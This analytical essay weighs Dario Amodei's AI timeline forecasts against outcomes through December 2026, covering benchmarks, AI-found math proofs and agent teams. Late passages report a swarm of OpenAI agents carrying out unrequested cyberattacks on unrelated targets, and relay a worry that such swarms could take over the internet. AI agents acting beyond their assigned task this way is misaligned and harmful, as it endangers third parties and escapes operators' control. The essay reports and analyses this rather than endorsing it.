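Amodei published his essay and spoke to Patel around the time of a $30 billion funding round, and Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later. The obvious objection is that a company in this position would want investors to hear a forecast of geniuses within a few years. He also contrasted Anthropic's careful planning and better margins with rivals who were "YOLOing", and this caution was useful for raising money because it appeals to nervous investors.

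One reply is that Amodei held these views before he had a company to fund. In 2019, while he was still at OpenAI, he gave scaling a 50% chance of leading to such AI. That helps explain where the belief came from, but not why his confidence rose to 90%. He would attribute the rise to the models' progress, while a critic might attribute it partly to his position as Anthropic's CEO.

A better reply to the claim that Amodei inflates his forecasts to raise money is that he was too pessimistic about revenue and profit, where exaggeration would have most helped him with investors. He guessed that revenue growth would slow, but it was on course to be about tenfold again for the year. He mentioned a profit in 2026 only as a possibility, and the company had an operating profit by the second quarter.

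Securities filings are another check, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in them. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible in its filing and mentioned the danger to humanity only briefly. But he also reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic therefore repeated a central part of Amodei's argument under that legal risk, although describing a plan is much safer than promising a date.

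Amodei also depends less on shareholders' approval than most chief executives do. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. These rules make it easier for Amodei to say things investors dislike, but the company still needs money, and with $900.9 billion of commitments it needs more than it did in February.

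The objection about Amodei's motives is a reason to discount his confidence, but it is much weaker against the parts of his case that others can check, such as Anthropic's revenue. Customers spent that money regardless of his motives. However, they were paying for the models of 2026, and their spending could reach trillions of dollars even if a "country of geniuses" never arrives.

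## His forecasts before and after, and how they turned out

Amodei had been making dated forecasts about AI for at least two and a half years when he gave Patel his in February 2026. These forecasts are a better check on his judgment than his motives are. Most of the dates he gave for powerful AI are still to come, but several of his dates for lesser milestones have passed.

### Lesser milestones

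Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by the speed of the chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, while their speed doubled every one to two years and the algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates multiply the power of AI systems by about 6 to 20 each year, or by 32 to 8,000 over two to three years. He urged the senators to make policy for the AI of two to three years ahead, which he thought might be radically different.

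His main warning was about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying how someone would carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Models could unreliably supply some of the difficult steps that are not on Google or in textbooks. Amodei extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to supply all of them if nobody put safeguards in place. About a week later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said "it could be 50-50".

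The window for that forecast closed in July 2026. Nobody can cleanly judge whether it was right, because companies did add safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, saying it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. This claim was weaker than the forecast, though it came only 22 months after the testimony. But in June 2026, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the ones AI had brought to cybersecurity, so he still expected the worst of the danger to come later. He was probably right that the risk would grow, but somewhat early on the date.

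He also told the senators that AI might produce "extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering in the same two to three years. In his January 2026 essay, halfway through that window, he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved math problems and improving at a similar rate in biology and physics. The forecast looks too early for most fields.

When Patel asked him in 2023 about human-level AI, Amodei said a model might soon seem "like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. He thought this "could happen in two or three years". In the February 2026 interview, Patel told him this forecast had been right, but Patel felt unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work.

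Patel's verdict seems fair, although he cited no formal test and remembered Amodei's "could happen" as something to expect. His disappointment is evidence against his own expectations more than against Amodei's. In 2023, Amodei had warned that a model this good at conversation might not take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He said that an AI that beats the average person at every task may still not help a thousand expert researchers much, and that companies take time to work out how to use a chatbot. Patel would later call that second argument, about diffusion, "cope". But Amodei also suspected that AI would pass all these thresholds "within a few years", and three years later it had not taken over most research even at Anthropic.

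His most precise forecast was about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. In November 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the best scores had risen from 3 or 4% to 50% in ten months and would probably reach 90% in another year. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, about 81%. Amodei had expected some slowing, since another year at the same pace would have taken the score past 100%, but progress slowed more than he expected. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026, 17 months after his forecast.

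In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that economists had not yet found a discernible effect on the labor market. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei replied that he had not claimed there was one at the time, but that he might now be seeing the beginnings of one in software. He said he could imagine Anthropic needing fewer junior employees, and later fewer mid-level ones, and he kept his forecast. Far fewer than half of those jobs had disappeared by December 2026, but the five-year period runs until May 2030.

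That same May, he predicted with 70 to 80% confidence that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. By June 2026, he could point to teams of "only a few people" with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Such a company could easily be worth a billion dollars, so the forecast may miss only because the company has a few employees instead of one.

Amodei also told the Davos audience that AI might be six to 12 months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August and did none of it fully autonomously. AI is furthest ahead in software, but it would have to improve a great deal to do the whole job by January 2027. When Amodei spoke to Patel a few weeks after Davos, he forecast end-to-end software engineering in one or two years.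 That was six months to a year later than his Davos forecast, though he sounded surer of the new date.

| When he spoke | Milestone | Confidence | Window | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI can supply every missing step of a biological attack, without safeguards | "Substantial risk"; "could be 50-50" | July 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear, since companies added safeguards |
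| July 2023 | "Extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering | "May" | July 2025 to July 2026 | Too early for most fields |
| August 2023 | AI seems like an educated person for an hour | "Could happen" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Right, in Patel's view |
| November 2024 | 90% on SWE-bench | "Probably" | By November 2025 | Missed by about five months |
| May 2025 | One-person company worth $1 billion | 70–80% | 2026 | No clear case, with weeks left |
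| May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | "Could" | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI does "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's job | "Might" | July 2026 to January 2027 | Unlikely in time |

The two forecasts with exact numbers were both too early. SWE-bench scores took 1.4 times as long as Amodei expected to reach 90%. He forecast that AI's share of Anthropic's merged code would reach 90% in three to six months, but it took at least 14, which is at least 2.3 times the longer estimate. Multiplying three years by the same factors would put the arrival of powerful AI between 2030 and 2033. Two cases are far too few to establish how early his forecasts tend to be.

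### Powerful AI, from 2024 to 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He then set the question of timing aside, because the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

A month later, Lex Fridman asked him for numbers. Amodei said he was "not at all confident", and that if he named 2026 or 2027, "a zillion people on Twitter" would repeat the years without the caveats. He explained that models had gone from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate in a year, and were starting to reach that of a PhD. Anyone who simply "eyeballs" that rate of progress, he said, will conclude that models will reach the goal by 2026 or 2027.

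Amodei called this method totally unscientific and did not fully believe in the straight line. He said developers might run out of data, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. He thought a "mild delay" was most likely, but could still imagine scenarios in which it took a hundred years, though fewer all the time. The Lex Fridman Podcast opened the episode with a clip of his answer that included the two years and the hundred years but left out his lack of confidence and the mild delay.

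He sounded more confident in early 2025. At Davos that January, he told The Wall Street Journal that he did not know whether AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2027, but that it would not take "a whole bunch longer". In a February statement on the Paris AI summit, he forecast the country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". In March, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI, by its weaker definition of the term, in late 2026 or early 2027.

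At Davos in January 2026, Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of his Paris forecast. He said he didn't think it would be "that far off". He said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. He thought it could easily take "a few years", but hardly more than that.

The table leaves out the lesser milestones, but the forecasts it includes still don't all describe exactly the same thing. For example, "better than humans at everything" is a higher standard than "most relevant fields". The windows for 2026 are counted from the month he spoke or wrote.

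| When | How he or Anthropic put it | Window | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "Could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest, no end date | Cannot fail |
| November 2024 | "2026 or 2027" on a straight line; "mild delay" most likely | 2026 to 2027, or somewhat later | Open |
| January 2025 | Perhaps 2027, not "a whole bunch longer" | 2027 or somewhat later | Open |
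| February 2025 | "Possibly" 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly" by 2030 | 2026 to 2030 | Open |
| March 2025 | "We expect" it | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Open for a few more months |
| January 2026, Davos | "Maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" | January 2027 to January 2028, or somewhat later | Not yet due |
| January 2026, essay | "Could be as little as 1–2 years away"; "a very strong chance" in the next few | January 2027 to about 2030 | Not yet due |
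| February 2026 | Even odds on one to three years; 90% on ten | February 2027 to February 2029; February 2036 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | "Likely" if scaling continues for "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 | Not yet due |

Only Anthropic's March 2025 forecast is close to its deadline. It is also the most confident forecast about a narrow period of time, and the company made it rather than Amodei alone.

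### What he remembered in February

Amodei told Patel he had said in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". He added that this was a hunch and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

The essay is considerably more cautious than that. It gives 2026 only as the earliest plausible year for powerful AI, and it mentions 2027 only in an estimate of how large data centers would be. The memory also leaves out the essay's statement that powerful AI could take much longer. A month after the essay, Amodei thought a delay was the most likely outcome.

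His version is much closer to Anthropic's statement to the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company presented this as something Amodei had written in the essay, but he had not. Amodei may have been remembering the company's paraphrase, or may have run his own statements together. He left out the caveats on his dates 15 months after predicting to Fridman that other people would do so.

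The mistake makes his record look worse than it is. By his own account, he forecast 2026, and powerful AI had not arrived by early December of that year. The essay's text allows for any year from 2026 onwards, so a later arrival would not make it wrong, but Amodei also cannot claim much credit for it if powerful AI arrives in 2027.

### Whether the date keeps moving

Amodei's October 2024 essay gave only an earliest date, so it doesn't show how far his expectation moved. The closest substitute is the "2026 or 2027" he gave Fridman that November, which has a midpoint of 1 January 2027. In February 2026, he told Patel one to two years, or maybe one to three, which puts the midpoint at August 2027 or February 2028.

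The forecasts can also be compared in other ways. Amodei gave the February range only even odds, so the end of the range is arguably his central date. In 2024 he also expected a mild delay, which might have meant a year.

| Central date in November 2024 | Central date in February 2026 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027, the middle of the range | August 2027 or February 2028, the middle of the range | 7 or 13 months later |
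| January 2027, the middle of the range | February 2028 or February 2029, the end of the range | 13 or 25 months later |
| January 2028, after a year's delay | February 2028 or February 2029, the end of the range | 1 or 13 months later |

His central date therefore probably moved by about a year in the 15 months between the two interviews. A simple ratio shows what that means:

s = months the forecast date moved / months that passed

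An s of 0 means the forecast date stays fixed, while an s of 1 means it moves back a month every month, so the milestone never gets closer. The window moved back 12 months in 15, which gives s = 0.8, so it got only 3 months closer in that time.

Extrapolating this to an arrival date would be a mistake, because the result depends on whether Amodei meant one to two years or one to three in February 2026. The middle of his range was 26 months away in November 2024. By February 2026 it was 18 months away on the first reading and 24 on the second. If the gap kept shrinking at the same rate, it would close in early 2029 on the first reading and in the 2040s on the second.

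Amodei extrapolates a curve, so his predicted date should stay fixed if progress follows that curve. A sliding date would be reasonable for someone who thought arrival was equally likely every year. But if Amodei's date moves a year later, either progress was slower than he expected or the goal was higher than he thought. He told Patel that progress had matched his expectations to within a year or two. That margin is wide enough to include the change in his date, but it doesn't explain why the date changed.

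The outer limit of his forecast seems to have moved further. In February 2025 he was "almost certain" it would arrive by 2030, and a year later he was 90% sure it would arrive by 2036. If "almost certain" means about 90%, the limit moved back five years in one year. Assuming a constant rate of arrival, his three-year hunch implies a 68% chance by the end of 2030, and the two-year version implies 82%. The comparison between the two limits may be unfair to him, because Patel had asked about ten years, and Amodei treated 90% as close to the highest confidence anyone could have about anything. When he chose his own words, at Davos and in the January essay, he still found it hard to imagine it taking more than a few years.

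Between January and June 2026, Amodei's forecast window moved later by about five months, as much time as had passed, from "1–2 years away" to "a year or two longer". But he became more confident. In January, he said powerful AI could take as little as one to two years, and in June he said it was "likely" in that time if the scaling laws held. That makes the June statement easier to prove wrong.

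For comparison, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that there was a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. At Davos in 2026 he said his timeline was much the same, although he later described it as five to ten years, which would be 2031 to 2036. Hassabis expects the natural sciences to take longer than coding because someone has to test the results, and he thinks one or two ingredients may be missing, such as the ability to come up with a good question. Amodei attributed their disagreement to different views of how soon AI would be able to improve itself, and conceded that Hassabis might be "just right" and he himself "just wrong".

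### Greenblatt's case against early 2027

Ryan Greenblatt argued in November 2025 that powerful AI was very unlikely by early 2027. His main evidence was the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Reaching powerful AI that soon would require progress much faster than that trend, and he did not think AI was speeding up its own development enough to make that happen. He also objected to assuming that powerful AI would follow as soon as AI could do all the engineering, because research requires other skills.

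In August 2025, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, by 1 March 2027 would have taken 6.2 doublings, or one every 92 days. That is faster than the pace Greenblatt had estimated, which was one doubling every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

| Days per doubling | Horizon on 1 March 2027 | When it reaches 167 hours |
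|---|---|---|
| 185 | 19 hours | September 2028 |
| 135 | 43 hours | November 2027 |
| 92 | 167 hours | March 2027 |

In 2026, the best models' horizon doubled about every 110 days, which was closer to the pace required for the early 2027 date than to the pace Greenblatt had seen in 2025. It reached about 40 hours by November 2026, more than three months sooner than it would have at the 2025 pace. But at the 2026 pace, it will still be only about 75 hours on 1 March 2027, less than half a working month.

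Greenblatt's conclusion therefore looks right for early 2027, but his reasons have weakened. AI has since sped up Anthropic's progress far more than he expected. His point about engineering has held up better, because by September Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code but could not run its research.

At the current pace, models will be able to do month-long tasks by about the start of July 2027, Greenblatt's deadline for calling Anthropic's forecast clearly false. However, they will succeed at those tasks only half the time. The forecast will probably still miss, but by much less than seemed likely in November 2025. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Greenblatt will have been right to dispute Anthropic's date, and Amodei's February hunch will also have been correct.

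### What a deliberate slowdown does to the dates

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, but that Anthropic could not simply slow down to match it because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. By September he had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited the faster progress that summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task.

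He gave no new date for powerful AI, but he worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027) a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He also wrote that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and that using this time on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. That delay would be as long as the whole wait he had described in June.

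In November 2026, Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had already delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News reported it on 30 November in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

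A six-week delay hardly affects the forecast. If it set back everything at Anthropic, Amodei's three years would end in late March 2029 instead of mid-February. The real effect is probably smaller, since the company can keep applying reinforcement learning to its existing models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a model and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would expose the company if it were using the announcement to disguise this. If the delay is real, it is better evidence of what Amodei believes than another essay would be, because he says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

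A longer slowdown would make a missed date much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast. Suppose a skeptic gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by February 2029, compared with Amodei's 50%. Without a slowdown, the chance of a miss is 80% if the skeptic is right and 50% if Amodei is, so a miss is 1.6 times as likely if the skeptic is right. Suppose there is also an even chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival by then, whoever is right. The chances of a miss rise to 90% and 75%, and a miss is only 1.2 times as likely if the skeptic is right. If such a slowdown is certain, a miss is no evidence about who was right.

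In 2023, Amodei told Patel that a slowdown for safety was the main thing that could stop AI from seeming like an educated human within three years. He gave no such condition in February 2026. He has since become a leading advocate of slowing down, which gives him some control over whether his forecast comes true.

The fairest solution is to extend the deadline by the time actually lost. If a slowdown lasts d months, the extension is

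x = d × (1 − v/v₀)

where v is the pace of progress during the slowdown and v₀ is the pace the forecast assumed. A complete stop of six weeks adds six weeks, and a year at half speed adds six months. The pace that matters is the one Amodei assumed in February, before AI sped up so much. If AI has doubled the pace and the companies then cut it in half, v equals v₀ and the extension is zero. A slowdown that only cancels the acceleration of 2026 would not excuse a miss in 2029.

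American companies can also delay the milestone by only a limited time on their own. Amodei wrote in November that their models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped development completely and Chinese companies did not, the delay would be about that long, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models. The end of his three-year range would then move to between August 2029 and February 2030. A longer delay would require Chinese companies to slow down too.

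## How far the AI of December 2026 meets the definition

None of Amodei's deadlines for the country of geniuses had passed by 5 December 2026, but AI was far closer to his definition than it had been in February. It had overtaken the best humans in mathematics, where a computer can check the work. Its results in biology and writing were much weaker, and it still failed at most ordinary freelance projects.

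### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, which would mean that the primes always occur at close to their expected frequency. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

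The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

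Alpöge supplied the problem and the line of attack. In his announcement, he says he took two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement.

The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov counted points by building a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. If a polynomial of degree D has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N ≤ D/m, so a high multiplicity gives a tight bound on N. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, which Alpöge thought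 would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

They took about six weeks, starting from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. By the end, Claude was using mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered, and he released the proof before he fully understood it.

It is hard to say how much his guidance mattered. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeta function's zeros, which two of the company's mathematicians examined. Claude later succeeded with an expert steering it, but the models had also improved by then. Even a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a proof until around 2035.

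### The Navier–Stokes equations

These equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that such a flow can break down. In the company's proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, and its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite.

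About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. OpenAI's staff did much of what a research director does. They chose the problem after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes groups and moved more agents over from other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the rest.

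The central strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had learned to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers into a flow that breaks down, but the force driving it was not smooth enough to qualify for the prize. The agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet, overcame that last obstacle. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, as calling the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

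Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with help from models including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the drafts he had put into Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, he got no answer about training. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the work before he published it, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his sessions helped improve its models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that a flow can also break down with no outside force.

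### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ arithmetic operations. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen reduced the known exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and that further work had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, which is the lowest possible because the answer has n² entries.

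An internal OpenAI model proved that ω, the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n, is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion operations, n^(9/4) is a billion and n² is a hundred million. The result does not make real computers faster, because it describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices.

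In October, OpenAI released a matrix multiplication method that reaches exponent 9/4, and several researchers soon found proofs of their own. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method for other computer scientists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, it could be used to keep shrinking a certain kind of network, one that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another part of the proof shows is possible. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had independently rebuilt the Lean proof and run two different checkers on it without errors (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

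*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model also proved something OpenAI's staff overlooked. While working toward the matrix result, the model showed that a circuit that checks a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list itself. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound like this since the 1970s, and two outside mathematicians noticed the proof after OpenAI published the paper. The episode shows how much the model can do without direction, but also that producing a result is a different skill from recognizing its importance.

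### What the proofs say about intelligence

In mathematics, AI now meets Amodei's standard. Very few Nobel or Fields medalists have solved even one problem as famous as those AI has solved. People chose these problems and supplied some of the key ideas, but the medalists built on other people's ideas too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, takes the Riemann proof as a sign of wider ability. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky says includes making better AI. Amodei had expected roughly this, but it does not resolve his one technical doubt, which was about work that nobody can reliably test.

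OpenAI's record shows how much testing matters. The company published a large collection of AI-written mathematics, which it described as "raw research data", with Lean proofs for only part of it. Maier reports that in October it withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. Biologists and engineers usually have no equivalent of Lean and must find errors through experiments or experience.

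### Biology, engineering and writing

AI has already contributed to a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is limited to that task, and the prize went to the people who chose the problem and designed the system.

General-purpose models have done more varied but less advanced work in biology. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin also chose the experiments and analyzed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Tests on cells supported the idea, but they fall far short of showing that the drug helps patients.

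In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had made gains in biology and physics similar to its gains in coding. He was describing how fast AI had improved and did not say that it had surpassed the best biologists. It is hard to name a biological discovery by AI that compares with the Riemann proof.

Engineering outside software is also hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test made up of many kinds of freelance project, including architecture and computer-aided design. The best model did only about a sixth of all the projects to a professional standard. Most professional engineers could presumably do the engineering projects, so a Nobel-level engineer could too.

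AI falls short of the definition most clearly in writing. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #196* that AIs "remain remarkably bad at it". This is one critic's opinion, but mathematicians who admire AI's proofs have made similar complaints. Buckmaster said the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". He also apologized for publishing a paper he called "AI slop".

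The Riemann proof has turned out to be harder for AI to explain than to shorten. Within five days, Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) tried to write a version that people could read, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. After two days he had a 265-page draft, which is fast for a person, but it still assumed thirteen statements without proof and so did not yet explain the proof.

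AI has passed the best people in math and perhaps in programming, two of the five fields Amodei names in his definition. It would need to pass them in at least one more to reach "most" of the five.

### Working alone for days or weeks

AI has completed some very large programming jobs with little supervision. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described how he moved Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of that project and put the AI bill at about $120,000. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the engineer estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

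These projects lasted as long as any task in Amodei's definition. However, rewriting a program suits AI unusually well, because the old program already specifies what the new one must do. An agent can run both and compare the results, much as Lean can check a proof. An employee asked to build a new product has no finished version to check the work against.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of ordinary work. It consists of 240 projects that real freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as video, graphic design, data analysis and architecture. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. The median project took around 11.5 hours and cost around $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. An agent gets the brief and any accompanying files, and does the whole project.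 Human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

| AI | Share of projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the test came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The Decoder reported these scores in the summer of 2026, about eight months after the test came out. Fable 5's score represents about 39 of the 240 projects. With so few projects, the margin of error is nearly five percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the rise from 2.5%.

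The freelance projects are about as long as the software and research tasks that the best public models completed half the time in METR's tests in May 2026, yet the best model succeeded at only one in six of the projects. Some of the difference comes from the kind of work, since a model that reads and writes text is at a disadvantage in animating a video. The standard also matters, because a paying client may reject work that would pass an automatic test.

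The score may already be out of date, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out later. The odds of success, p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, rose from 0.026 to 0.192 in eight months, a factor of about 7.5. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would reach a 50% success rate in early 2027. But half of the improvement came between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so this extrapolation is little better than a guess.

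Even a high score would not fully meet Amodei's definition. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so success on them would not amount to automating a whole profession. A freelancer also has to find out what a client wants. Models still learn little on the job and make too many mistakes on long desktop tasks.

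### How many copies, how fast and how well they cooperate

The Navier–Stokes project gives some idea of how fast a team of AI agents works. OpenAI reports that its agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each produced

130 billion / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens per second

A person who types a 500-word page in twelve minutes produces slightly less than one token per second, so each agent wrote about 44 times as fast. This is well within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed. But the comparison measures only how much the agents wrote, and many of those tokens must have gone into ideas that failed.

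Amodei's definition calls for millions of copies, and ten thousand agents are only 1% of one million. Prices allow a rough estimate of how many copies a company could run. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens, the total for all the problems OpenAI attempted, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with this estimate.

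At $6.5 million for 880,000 agent-hours, each agent cost about $7.40 an hour, close to the US federal minimum wage. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion, or about $9.2 million an hour, would pay for about 1.25 million agents working around the clock at that rate.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. It applies OpenAI's price to Anthropic's revenue and ignores the cost of the text that agents read. Many of Anthropic's customers use cheaper models, which would raise the number of copies, but the model that solved Navier–Stokes was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and probably cost more to run. Still, the estimate suggests that the leading companies are already selling something like a million copies' worth of work. The number of copies is therefore unlikely to delay the country of geniuses for long once a single copy is good enough.

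The agents also cooperated to some extent. They sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, or about one per agent every 20 minutes, and together they solved a problem that no one else had solved. OpenAI's staff helped by pooling what the groups had learned. In a more disturbing case, described in the September essay, OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. Such agents can coordinate, but a company would need them to do so reliably and on the task it had set.

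### Controlling laboratory equipment

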